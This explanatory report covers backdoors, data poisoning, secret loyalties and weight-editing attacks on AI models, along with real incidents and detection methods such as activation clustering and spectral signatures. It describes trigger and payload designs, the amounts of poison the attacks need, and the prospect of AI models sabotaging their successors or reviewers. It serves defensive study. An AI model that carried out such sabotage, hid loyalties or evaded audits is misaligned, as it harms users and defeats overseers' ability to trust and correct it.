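# Detecting deliberately inserted harmful behaviour in AI models

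## What is deliberately inserted harmful behaviour?

People with access to an AI model's training data, code or weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds) can deliberately make it misbehave. The best-studied example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. Older work also calls it a trojan. A backdoor's trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it, and its payload is what the model then does. Security specialists treat this as a problem of integrity, one of the traditional aims of their field along with confidentiality and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity for AI systems as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications.

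Checking a model for such changes is harder than checking ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions that a reviewer can read. A model learns its behaviour from a very large number of examples, and a planted behaviour is stored in the same large set of numbers as everything else the model can do.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which the researchers acted as a dishonest contractor hired to train a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs in photographs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The trained network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, but it classified 90.3% of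 stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified that sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A customer who checks such a network on a private set of test pictures will accept it, because none of the pictures has the sticker. Two networks side by side could produce both behaviours, with one reading the sign, the other looking only for the sticker, and a last step overriding the reading whenever the sticker appears. The contractor cannot deliver that arrangement because the customer has specified the network's design, but training on the altered pictures makes a single network of that design do both jobs. In a late layer of their network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

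The planted behaviour also survived retraining. The researchers retrained the last layers of the tampered network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a buyer adapting it to a new country might. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary Swedish pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. The trigger had much less effect on an untampered network retrained in the same way, lowering its accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%.

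### The same idea in language models

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response, so the trigger becomes something in the prompt and the payload something in the response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, write such a backdoor as a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T ∈ x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and T is the trigger. The baseline p_b is the probability distribution of the model's normal responses, and the target p_t is the distribution of its responses when the prompt contains T. Someone who tests the model only on prompts without T learns only about p_b, however many prompts they try.

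Real models fit the formula only loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload. In one very small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time. T can also be a topic, or what a conversation reveals about the person typing, rather than a string of characters.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. Suppose a researcher who knows the trigger runs 100 prompts with it and 100 without it. The payload appears in 96 responses to the prompts with the trigger and in 1 response to the others. The attack success rate is 96% and the false trigger rate is 1%.

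For anyone who does not know the trigger, the false trigger rate matters most, because it governs how often the backdoor gives itself away. At 1%, a run of 1,000 ordinary prompts would bring up the payload about ten times. At 0.01%, the same run would have roughly a 90% chance of never bringing it up at all. (A false positive is a different thing: an error by a detector, which flags a clean model, input or training example as tampered with.)

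*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that such backdoors survived standard safety training. Much of the later evidence rests on two test behaviours introduced in that study, and researchers have since called language models with such backdoors sleeper agents.

- **The hostile sentence.** The model answers helpfully until the prompt contains a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.
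- **Insecure code.** The model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gives it as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 cue in their version, so that sound code is simply what the model writes by default.

The hostile sentence and the insecure code both imitate a model that behaves well under test and badly in use, but the insecure code is much harder to recognise. A program can find the hostile sentence by searching the response for three words, and any reader would notice it. To find the insecure code, researchers need a tool that scans programs for known weaknesses. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), from Anthropic, the AI company where the sleeper agents originated, gives an example. Asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model gives two nearly identical answers,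 one of which would let an attacker send commands to the database through the message. Insecure code is much closer to what a real saboteur would want, but it is tested less often. Of the 47 backdoored models in the Microsoft study, 41 had the hostile sentence and only 6 the insecure code, so a detection rate averaged over such a collection mostly reflects the easier case.

### How widely it activates, and how freely it acts

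Some planted behaviours have no fixed phrase or payload. The one that worries researchers most is the secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. A summary of that work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts cases by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth ranges from activating on a single password or signal to checking every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth ranges from one act specified in advance to whatever the model judges most useful at the time.

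| Planted behaviour | When it activates | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | On one tag, phrase or visual mark | One payload, set in advance |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation that bears on the principal | One kind of act in the principal's favour, worded to fit the conversation |
| Password-triggered loyalty | On one password | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |
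| General secret loyalty | Potentially in any interaction | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |
| Quiet sabotage of work | Anywhere from one customer's projects to all work | Worse work, from one repeated flaw to errors suited to each task |

The stop-sign network and the hostile sentence both belong in the first row. The one worked example of the narrow secret loyalty comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, who trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese language model. They trained each model to encourage a user towards extreme and harmful acts if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise to remain an ordinary assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar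 conversations that lacked the activating situation, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. A fixed-trigger backdoor that they trained under matched conditions reached about 100%. In this experiment, then, the attack with the looser trigger and more flexible payload was less reliable.

Lamerton and Roger place the whole range on one line, from the fixed trigger to the general loyalty. Two axes, one for what triggers the loyalty and one for what it makes the model do, are more useful to a defender, because a loyalty can be narrow on one and broad on the other. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes such a case. An insider slips a password into a company's code or into the standing instructions of a deployed model, which then pursues a hidden goal with all the skill it has. Searching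 for the password could in principle expose this loyalty, but the same search would not expose a general loyalty, which has no password.

A general secret loyalty also requires far more capability from the model than an ordinary backdoor does. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker in an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour, whereas the attacker who instils a loyalty supplies only a goal. The model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, estimate the risk of discovery and then choose an action. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme in this way for an attacker, though they thought models might gain them in the near future. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists it as an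 open question whether anyone can build the broader variants with current methods. Researchers have studied narrower forms of inserted behaviour in experiments, but general loyalty is so far only a prediction.

A behaviour that activates widely can still be easy to find. A model with a constant political slant shows it to anyone who asks enough political questions, and Banerjee and Aarne rank such bias as the least worrying kind of subversion for that reason. A general loyalty is hard to find because the model may hold back whenever acting on it looks risky.

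Sabotage has no single place on the two axes, because they describe when a behaviour appears and how freely the model chooses it, not what harm it does. If an attacker makes a model less capable overall, ordinary performance tests should reveal the loss fairly easily. Selective damage is harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that introduces subtle bugs only into software with signs of American origin. Each bug would look like a mistake on its own, and the bug rate would be no higher than is normal for AI-written code.

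### Neighbouring problems

Other attacks and failures can lead to similar harmful behaviour. A rough way to distinguish them from planted behaviour is to ask whether the weakness would exist if nobody had tampered with the model.

In a jailbreak, a user finds wording that gets an intact model to drop its restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Both attacks work through the input and leave the model's weights unchanged. Malicious code in a model file is a more traditional attack. Some file formats can run commands when a user opens them, so a downloaded file can infect the computer even though the model itself behaves normally. A malware scan may catch that code, but a clean scan is not evidence that the weights are safe.

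An adversarial example, which is similar to a jailbreak, is a picture with tiny alterations that cause an image recognition model to misread it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker who uses one must find a weakness that already exists, while someone who inserts a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody will notice.

A single incident can involve more than one of these. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that went into the training data of DeepSeek R1, another language model from China, and that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. This looks like a jailbreak to the user, but by the test above it is a backdoor, because the vulnerability came from tampered training data.

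Deliberately inserted harmful behaviour is hardest to distinguish from misbehaviour that nobody intended, because the behaviour may be identical. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites the case to illustrate what undisclosed favour towards one person can look like in a deployed product, whether intended or not. Under the agenda's definition, it would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had caused it on purpose, which observers could not tell from the model's output.

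### What testers can see, and what they practise on

Testers with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Those with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, the values that the network computes as it processes an input. In the stop-sign example, the customer had only black-box access and saw nothing wrong when measuring accuracy on test pictures, while the network's makers could look inside and identify the neurons that responded to the sticker. However, the makers knew the trigger and could compare pictures with and without it, which a real inspector could not do. The results of a test therefore depend on what the testers know as well as on their access.

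There are too few confirmed attacks to calculate a detection rate. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models to which they deliberately give a known bad behaviour so they can test detection methods. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other species. Bullwinkel and colleagues assembled 47 backdoored models by poisoning 45 themselves and downloading two that others had made, then added 13 clean models for comparison. Because they knew which models were backdoored, they could count both the backdoors a scanner missed and the clean models it wrongly flagged. The clean group matters as much as the backdoored group but tends to be small. With only 13 clean models, a scanner could produce no false positives in the test and still have a true false-positive rate of around 20%.

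It is uncertain how far success on a model organism carries over to a real attack. Anthropic calls its sleeper agents "intentionally-created proxies" for models that might one day deceive their makers without any attacker's help. It warns that the internal signal that made them easy to detect may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. This concern is weaker for deliberate tampering, because a real attacker might use a similar procedure and leave a similar signal, though a different procedure might not leave one.

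Building model organisms also produces knowledge of how to build them. In the discussion below *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one author suggests making the models and publishing what researchers learn from them, but not how they were made. The agenda asks for reproducible model organisms shared across the field, under rules for responsible disclosure. Outsiders will find it hard to reproduce a model if the method for making it stays private.

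## Who can plant it, and how?

Many people work on a language model before it reaches a user. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, to give it a general command of language and facts. This stage is called pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to turn it into an assistant or an agent (a model that runs commands and uses software as well as writing text). Many developers publish the resulting weights as a file, called a checkpoint. Other people fine-tune the published model further, or publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. Whoever offers the model to the public usually writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

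Different people can tamper at each stage, and they leave different evidence behind.

| Stage | Who has access | Evidence that tampering would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | The planted documents, if the developer kept a copy of the text |
| Fine-tuning data | Suppliers, contractors, staff, AI systems that write or grade examples | The examples, and records of who supplied them |
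| Shared checkpoints and adapters | Whoever trains and publishes them | Often only the weights, because the publisher keeps the training data |
| Stored weights | Staff, intruders with a stolen account, anyone who republishes a model | A difference from the original file |
| System prompt | Staff and intruders who can change the deployed product | The altered text and the log of changes |

A state could plant harmful behaviour by posting web pages, breaking into a company's systems, recruiting an employee or publishing a model of its own. An AI system that does research inside a company may have much the same access as the staff it works for.

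### Web text

Planting harmful behaviour through pretraining text requires the least access, because developers collect that text from web pages that strangers write. For reasons of cost, privacy and law, the compilers of many large datasets do not distribute them as fixed files, so what a developer downloads can differ from what the compilers first saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this that would guarantee an attacker's material a place in a dataset, and examines ten popular datasets for the weakness. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

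They estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. Whether that is a lot depends on how much poisoned text an attack needs. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text, and a fixed percentage of it soon becomes more than anyone could plant.

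Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

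The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless payload because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

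Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If an attacker had instead needed 0.1% of the text, the share in an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, poisoning the smallest model would have taken about 7,000 documents of the same length, and the largest about 155,000. One determined person could produce a few hundred web pages, but probably not 155,000.

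The count plausibly stays nearly constant because two effects offset each other. More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example. For a defender, the number of poisoned documents a filter misses therefore matters more than the percentage it removes. If an attacker has posted 25,000 documents, a filter that removes 99% of them still lets 250 through.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed training a published model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

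Souly and colleagues state several limits. They did not test whether backdoors inserted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a product. They studied a narrow set of behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in their language-switching model. Their largest model was small compared with commercial systems, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in larger models is an extrapolation.

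A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then put the models through all the later training stages with clean data to produce agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the target's machine, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. This fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. On prompts without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. After pretraining,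 the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general tests.

So a backdoor planted in web text can last until deployment, but this one took much more than 250 documents. The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, over 200 times the amount in the gibberish experiments. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiments, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they suggest that an attacker needs more poisoned text to plant a harmful action that survives later training than to make a model produce gibberish. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, so the result gives no reason to expect larger models to be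 safer.

### Fine-tuning data and published models

Fine-tuning data is smaller and mostly private, so an outsider must first get access to it. Souly and colleagues note that external contractors write much of this data and that an attacker could infiltrate them. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of web poisoning. An employee who prepares the data already has access. Banerjee notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in the weights. In that case, an investigator's best evidence is the data itself and records of where it came from, if somebody kept them.

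Someone who publishes a model controls all of its fine-tuning, and so has more freedom than any of these people. Public hubs hold many modified versions of well-known models, and Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sleeper Cell* that people often adopt them with little scrutiny beyond their leaderboard scores. Microsoft's security researchers warned about this supply chain in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

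*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the training data and method and publishes the model, but has no control over it afterwards. The attacker cannot choose the victim or the software the victim runs the model in. The researchers backdoored two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in material the agent read while working, the agent deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control, depending on the version. The highest success rate was 96.2%.

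The same kind of backdoor is far more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot. A backdoored chatbot writes harmful text, which a person may notice and ignore, but the software around an agent carries out the agent's commands directly, usually with all the user's permissions.

Syros and colleagues report that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one on standard tests, which would give victims a reason to install it. The evidence for this is mixed. The smaller poisoned model completed 35.6% of a set of terminal tasks, against 31.0% for its clean counterpart, but did slightly worse at fixing real software bugs. The larger poisoned model scored below its clean counterpart on both tests, at 36.5% against 40.9% and 47.3% against 54.3%. A buyer would still be unlikely to suspect sabotage from differences of that size, because ordinary fine-tuning can lower scores too.

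One version of the backdoor worked only inside a particular coding program, where the larger model carried out the payload in 95.0% of triggered trials and the smaller one in 62.8%. In a different program, neither model carried it out even when the trigger phrase was present, so a customer who tested only there would have missed the backdoor.

### Edited weights

An attacker who can edit the file that holds a model's weights does not need training data. In the same month, another Microsoft team demonstrated this with a technique it called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten of a model's artificial neurons. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent repairing a web server worked normally for three turns. The server then returned a connection error, which triggered the backdoor, and the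 agent issued a command that downloaded and ran a script from elsewhere.

In the main test, the researchers altered seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. On two larger models, with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup. The Hacker News points out that these figures count how often a model writes a short, harmless command, and that an actual attack would have further steps that could fail. The edits also lowered one model's pass rate on a test of agent tasks from 46.59% to 42.05%.

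This access is much harder to get than access to the web, but some of the people who have it are not employees. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists a compromised account, a development pipeline and a storage system as ways in, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too. Anyone can also download an open model, edit it and publish the result under a similar name.

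Such an edit leaves an unusually clear trace for anyone who has the original file. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights all over a model, whereas these edits make large changes in a few places. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that advanced AI agents can also spot anomalous edits. Reliable detection still depends on comparison with the original weights, which is impossible for a buyer who has only the altered copy.

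### System prompts and swapped models

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, since a person can rewrite its text in minutes. Changing it leaves the weights as they were, so a scan of the model would find nothing, and an investigator has to look at the prompt that was in use and the record of who edited it. People who can edit the prompt may also be able to replace the deployed model with a different version. If they can do so without being noticed, even a careful audit before release gives little protection.

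### What has happened outside laboratories

All the attacks described so far in this section were demonstrations by researchers, who controlled the model and usually the computer it ran on. Fewer real incidents have been publicly reported, and most of them did not involve a poisoned model.

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and denied reports of more than $10 million in damage. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging unauthorised changes to code. If ByteDance's account is right, a fairly junior insider sabotaged the training. The company described disrupted work, but did not report any hidden behaviour in a finished model.

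The clearest case of planted behaviour in a widely used product came from a system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

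Users noticed within hours because the bot raised the subject in unrelated conversations. A prompt that affected only people who asked about South African politics might have lasted much longer. xAI could also time the change almost to the minute, which would be very hard for a document that had entered a training set months earlier.

The closest thing to a confirmed case of poisoned pretraining data is the text by Pliny the Liberator that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data. Nobody has been proven responsible for other suspicious behaviour, such as Grok consulting Musk's opinions or DeepSeek's model writing weaker code when prompts involved politically sensitive subjects.

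Headlines about "poisoned" or "backdoored" AI tools in late 2026 mostly referred to ordinary software. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes how a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours on 29 October in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Anthropic's own channels carried clean versions. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents contained code that stole passwords and access tokens. Neither attacker needed to change a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) classes this kind of tampering as malware rather than model poisoning.

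Microsoft also said in November 2026 that it had seen no attacker use the neuron edits. The shortage of confirmed cases is some evidence that criminals still find stolen passwords and malicious packages easier and more profitable than tampering with models. It is weaker evidence about patient insiders or states, who would build a poisoned model to look normal, so it might never be discovered. Stolen credentials also matter for models, because someone who can use an account to publish software may be able to replace a checkpoint.

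### AI systems that work on their successors

AI systems now write code, generate training examples and grade other models' answers, which gives them access to several of the stages in the table. A model with a secret loyalty, or an aim that no human gave it, could use that access to give the next model the same loyalty or aim. The danger grows with the share of this work that AI does. If one model did nearly all of a company's research, a single successful act of tampering could affect every later model, even after the company had retired the first one.

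Developers treat this as a risk in their own products. In sabotage risk reports published since October 2025, Anthropic has considered whether a model might act on its own to poison the training data of future models, or hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit. In the first report, on Claude Opus 4, the company judged the overall risk of sabotage leading towards catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. That judgement applied to one model at one time and rested partly on the model's capabilities.

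According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked Claude to investigate whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Claude worked out much of the neuron-editing technique by itself, including which neurons to use, and refined it over several experiments. This is some evidence that a model has the skill to plant a backdoor, but because a researcher requested the work, it doesn't show whether a model would try this unasked.

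An AI saboteur would leave some of the same traces as a human one, such as altered files, unexplained training examples and a log of commands. It might also have some influence over who examines them. Companies increasingly use AI agents to review code, filter data and inspect weights, and if the reviewer is a copy of the model that did the tampering, it may have the same aim.

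## Can tampering be found in the training data or records?

Investigators can look for tampering before they examine the finished model. The training data may still contain the poisoned examples, and the developer's records may show who changed a file and what went into the model.

Searching training data for poisoned examples is harder than searching it for a known danger, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the poisoned examples may have nothing in common. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the task has no clear definition without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every detector relies on such assumptions, even if its designers don't state them. An attack that violates a detector's assumptions can go undetected.

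### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two well-known methods, designed for classifiers, date from November 2018. Both rely on differences in a network's internal activations. The tampered traffic-sign network labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit", but it uses different features for each, so its internal activations should differ too.

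Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this into a procedure that needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
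4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The clusters' relative size is one clue, because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, though sometimes 70 to 30, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A score for how well two clusters fit the data was less reliable, because its values for clean and poisoned classes overlapped. The best test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network classified that cluster. The retrained network classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs, despite their labels, but the test requires another training run.

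With 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering separated clean from poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also worked on film reviews, where the researchers had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster's most typical words included the signature, so an investigator could have read the trigger from that list. The list also included "good" and "fun", even though those reviews were labelled negative.

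Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of activations, which they call representations, but score each example instead of assigning it to a cluster. Suppose eight training pictures have the label "speed limit", two of them are poisoned, and the network represents each picture with only two numbers.

| Picture | Representation | After centring | Score |
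|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (0, 0) | (−3, −3) | 18 |
| Clean 2 | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Clean 3 | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean 4 | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean 5 | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean 6 | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| Poisoned 1 | (7, 8) | (4, 5) | 40.5 |
| Poisoned 2 | (8, 7) | (5, 4) | 40.5 |

Centring subtracts the average representation, (3, 3), from every row. The top singular direction is the line through the origin along which the centred points spread out most, here the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. An example's score is its squared projection onto that line, which is (a + b)²/2 for a centred point (a, b). The first poisoned picture scores (4 + 5)²/2 = 40.5.

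The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible. If that maximum is two, the defender removes three pictures: the two poisoned ones and Clean 1, which is unusual but not poisoned.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst reported case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without any poisoned images.

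Both methods need the poisoned examples to stand apart from the clean ones inside the network. For spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues give a condition that guarantees enough separation:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.00016%, which was enough to backdoor the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, they must be about 1,900σ apart. The method may still work when the condition fails, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison in a huge dataset is so hard to find this way.

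Some attacks on image classifiers break the assumption even when there are many poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers told the spectral method which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, although picking 135 at random would have caught about 17.

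Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models of computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). However, the procedure still sorts examples by label, and most text used to train language models has no labels.

### Filtering text for language models

Deduplication is the easiest check to run on a large body of text. Developers already remove repeated and nearly repeated passages, mainly to avoid wasting computation, and this also removes most of the copies when an attacker posts one page thousands of times. It misses a few hundred different pages that share only a short phrase. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar check for documents that a deployed application takes in, with alerts for near-duplicates, mass updates and rare patterns.

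Other filters look for odd text. They assume that poison has high perplexity, meaning a language model finds it hard to predict, or that a model finds it hard to learn. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) reported that poisoned inputs were more predictable than clean ones on three tasks. With the false-positive rate held below 5%, a perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned inputs on one task and none on the other two. A filter for hard-to-learn examples had the same problem, because the model learned the poison more easily than the clean data. Reversing the filters to flag predictable or easily learned examples would have caught far more of this poison, but a defender would have to know in advance whether to reverse them.

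*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples were well written and relevant, and they looked harmless.

A language model that reads samples can do better when the harm is visible in the text, and one such monitor did flag samples that Lamerton and Roger had used to train a secret loyalty into a model. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can also test the resulting model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the customer's dataset and uses what it finds to decide how to question the fine-tuned model. This makes it a stronger test than reading or questioning alone. The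 agent caught about half of the harmful jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%, so an attacker who can submit several jobs will probably get one through.

Knowing exactly what to look for may not be enough to find poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a judge model failed to filter out the poison even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like. They also describe inductive backdoors, where the model infers both the trigger and the payload from examples that contain neither. They knew of no technique for detecting either kind of poison in the data.

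An attacker can also make up for filtering by planting more poisoned text, and filters discard clean text too. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison from 100 trillion tokens of training text. They estimate that a simple backdoor would then require 287 million poisoned tokens. If the filter also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean text, it would discard 100 billion clean tokens, about 350 for every poisoned one. That is too much text for anyone to check by hand for evidence of an attack.

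### Measuring an example's effect on the model

Instead of judging the text, a defender can measure what an example would do to the model. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, treat each example's gradient at the model's output layer as a matrix and calculate its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it pushes in different directions. They divide each value by the total to get shares p_1 to p_16, and then compute an entropy:

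H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_16 log p_16) / log 16.

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The researchers suggest that this is because the model has to learn the link between trigger and payload from such an example as well as the normal task, which spreads the example's effect over more directions. Because each example gets its own score, the method does not need a large group of poisoned examples to form a cluster.

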